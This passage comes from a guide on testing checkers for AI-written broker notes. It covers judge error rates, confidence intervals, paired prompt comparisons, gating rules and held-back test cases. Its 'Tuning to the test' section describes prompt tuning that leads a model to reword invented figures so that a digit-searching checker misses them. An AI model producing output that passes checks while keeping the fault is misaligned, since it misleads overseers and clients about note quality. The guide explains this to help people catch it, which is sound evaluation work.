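Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on the hand labels when the judge is poor, got the direction of the difference right but not its size. Fiedler advises publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when those rates differ. A broker who replaces the model that writes the notes therefore needs new hand labels, even if the checker stays the same.

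Error rates also depend on a text's subject and date. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references to older papers and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Much of that period came after its training data ended. A judge model with an old training cutoff could reject "chief executive Priya Raman" for the same reason. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly affected how the models ranked.

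A threshold that works on one kind of text may be useless on another. *HalluScan* (2026) reports tests on scientific questions, where 93% of the answers were faulty, and on common-sense questions, where 2.5% were. Thresholds tuned on data where faults were common had an F1 score of about 0.06 on the common-sense set. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that are right. Flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend always tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another.

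Some evidence suggests, however, that results on seeded errors can carry over to real ones. The *HalluPeer* detector was trained only on seeded errors but found all 20 real ones, though with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 84%. Its results also changed little when a different model wrote the seeded errors. How well error rates carry over seems to depend on the task, so the broker has to measure it.

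### Is the new version better?

A broker might change the prompt and find that the share of notes with invented figures falls from 10% to 5%. How strongly this suggests that the new prompt is better depends on how many notes were checked and whether both prompts were tested on the same cases.

The usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 2 failures in 20, it runs from −3% to 23%. For no failures in 20, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 clean notes had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. One is the Wilson interval, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

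( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of 3% to 30% for 2 failures in 20, and 0% to 16% for 0 in 20. In *FinVerBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 clean accounts, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 8.2%.

Both versions should run on the same cases, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free gain in precision. Suppose the old prompt fails 30 of 200 cases and the new one fails 20. Treated as separate samples, the improvement is 5 percentage points with a margin of 6.5, which could easily be chance. The paired results contain more information:

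| | New prompt fixes | New prompt breaks | Chance of a split this uneven if neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 14 cases | 4 cases | 3% |
| Result B | 25 cases | 15 cases | 15% |

Both results have the same totals, but only the first is good evidence of an improvement. The comparison uses McNemar's test, which ignores the cases on which the versions agree. *evalci* (2026), a free program for such comparisons, calculates the test's p-value exactly when fewer than 25 cases differ. It also gives an interval for the size of the improvement, which a broker needs because a real improvement can be too small to matter.

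Small tests often can't show whether a changed prompt helped. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs each flawed item with a valid one. On one group of items, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items with the original prompt and 18 of 20 with a changed one. It rejected four that it had missed before and missed one that it had rejected. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 38% of the time. The interval for the change in the rejection rate runs from −7 to +37 percentage points.

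#### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running a case several times reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of cases. In Miller's example, which assumes right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per case, writing new cases is better than adding more runs.

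The earlier test plan had 40 traps, each in four wordings, with five runs per wording. That makes 800 notes, but only 40 separate situations. Treating the notes as 800 independent results would make the margin of error far too small. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct margin was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Averaging the results for each trap first, or resampling whole traps when calculating the interval, corrects the problem.

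Miller also advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the system being tested, and can make the overall estimate noisier by turning a case that fails 40% of the time into one that always passes.

A good final check is to compare a version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The test also includes changes known to have an effect. If a broker's method finds a significant difference between two sets of answers produced with the same prompt, the method needs fixing.

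### Which faults stop a note

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm the fault would cause and how often the flag is right. An invented cash flow figure is serious enough to keep a note from clients, but if only 28% of the flags are right, automatic rejection would discard 124 sound notes to stop 49 faulty ones. The program should hold such a note for a person to decide. It can reject a note automatically when the evidence is specific and the check has very few false alarms.

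| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The figure conflicts with the release for the same measure and period | Reject, and show the writer both figures |
| The figure has no source in the pack | Hold until a person finds a source or removes it |
| A dated record names someone else in the post | Reject, and show the record |
| The record has no entry for the post | Send to a person |
| The forecast is stronger than the evidence | Send to a person, or rewrite and check again |
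| An important fact is missing | Send to a person |
| The only warning is a low confidence score | Publish if the other checks pass, but put it high on the list for spot checks |

A missing source is weaker evidence of an error than a conflicting one. When Kim and colleagues gave models access to several databases of research papers, the models tended to flag a reference if any one database lacked it. Each database lacks some genuine papers, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 13% to 43%.

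A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program settled the clear references and passed only the doubtful ones to a language model. Recall rose to 99.0% and the false positive rate fell to 3.7%. At those rates, the 1,000 notes would produce about 85 flags instead of 173, and more than half would be correct. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

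Setting tolerances involves the same trade-off. Guo and colleagues found that tighter tolerances caught 89% of the wrong figures that were close to the right value, but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. They recommend that a person verify every figure when small errors have serious consequences.

#### Test the gate as well

Even an accurate checker helps only if something acts on its results. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic gate approved all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers then confirmed 23 defects in that batch. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted suspected bugs in 125, but its scores did not affect the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

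The correction formula can't help in such a case, because a gate that never flags anything provides no information about the fault rate. Before going live, a broker should send a few seeded notes through the whole system and confirm that it stops them.

#### Why the three scores should stay separate

It is tempting to average the results for fabrication, overconfidence and outdated facts into a single quality score. Suppose two versions of a model each write 100 notes:

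| | Notes with an invented figure | Overconfident notes | Notes with an outdated fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 30 | 6 | 12% |
| Version B | 12 | 15 | 6 | 11% |

Version B has the better average, but using it would send 12 invented figures to clients. An editor can soften version A's wording quickly, but has to search for a source for each invented figure. The three checks also have different error rates, so an average of raw flags may mostly reflect which check raises the most false alarms.

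Testers should set a separate limit for each fault before the test. If a broker requires fewer than 1% of notes to contain an invented figure, it can be 95% confident that a version of the model meets that limit after checking 299 notes and finding no invented figures. If any of the 299 notes contains one, the broker needs a larger sample or a better model.

#### When to refresh the cases

A check needs retesting after any change to the model, the prompt or the checker. *FinVerBench* shows that an older version's results can't be assumed to hold for a newer one, since Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean accounts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them all.

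A vendor's service can also change without notice. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate on the same references rose from 7.2% to 15.4% between May and September 2026. Running a small fixed set of controls every week would reveal a shift like that. The test cases need updating when a fact in them changes, after each results season, and whenever a client finds an error the checks missed.

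### Tuning to the test

Suppose a broker tries 20 prompts on the same 50 cases and keeps the best. Even if every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%, there is about an even chance that at least one prompt will fail on at most one case, assuming independent results. The winner then appears to have a failure rate of 2% or less, but will fail on about 10% of new notes.

Tuning can also lead a model to write text that passes the checker but still has the fault. A program that searches for digits will flag "Free cash flow was $57 million", but it may overlook "about a seventh of revenue turned into free cash". If the broker keeps changing the prompt until the flags stop, the final prompt may encourage sentences like the second. The broker could discover this by reading a random sample of the notes that passed, but not by rerunning the same checker.

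The usual protection is to hold some cases back. The team writes prompts and sets thresholds using the development cases, and runs the held-back cases only when it is ready to decide. It should hold back all the cases about a company together, since two notes about Norwick's quarter share the same figures and traps. Such overlap is easy to miss. In *HALLMARK*, 109 of the 244 faulty references in the hidden set are altered versions of genuine ones in the public data, so a tool that had memorised the public data would have an advantage.

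If the new prompt fails on the held-back cases and the team uses the failures to improve it, those cases have become development cases, and the team needs fresh ones for the next decision. The team should record each use of the held-back set, including failed attempts, because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the ninth.
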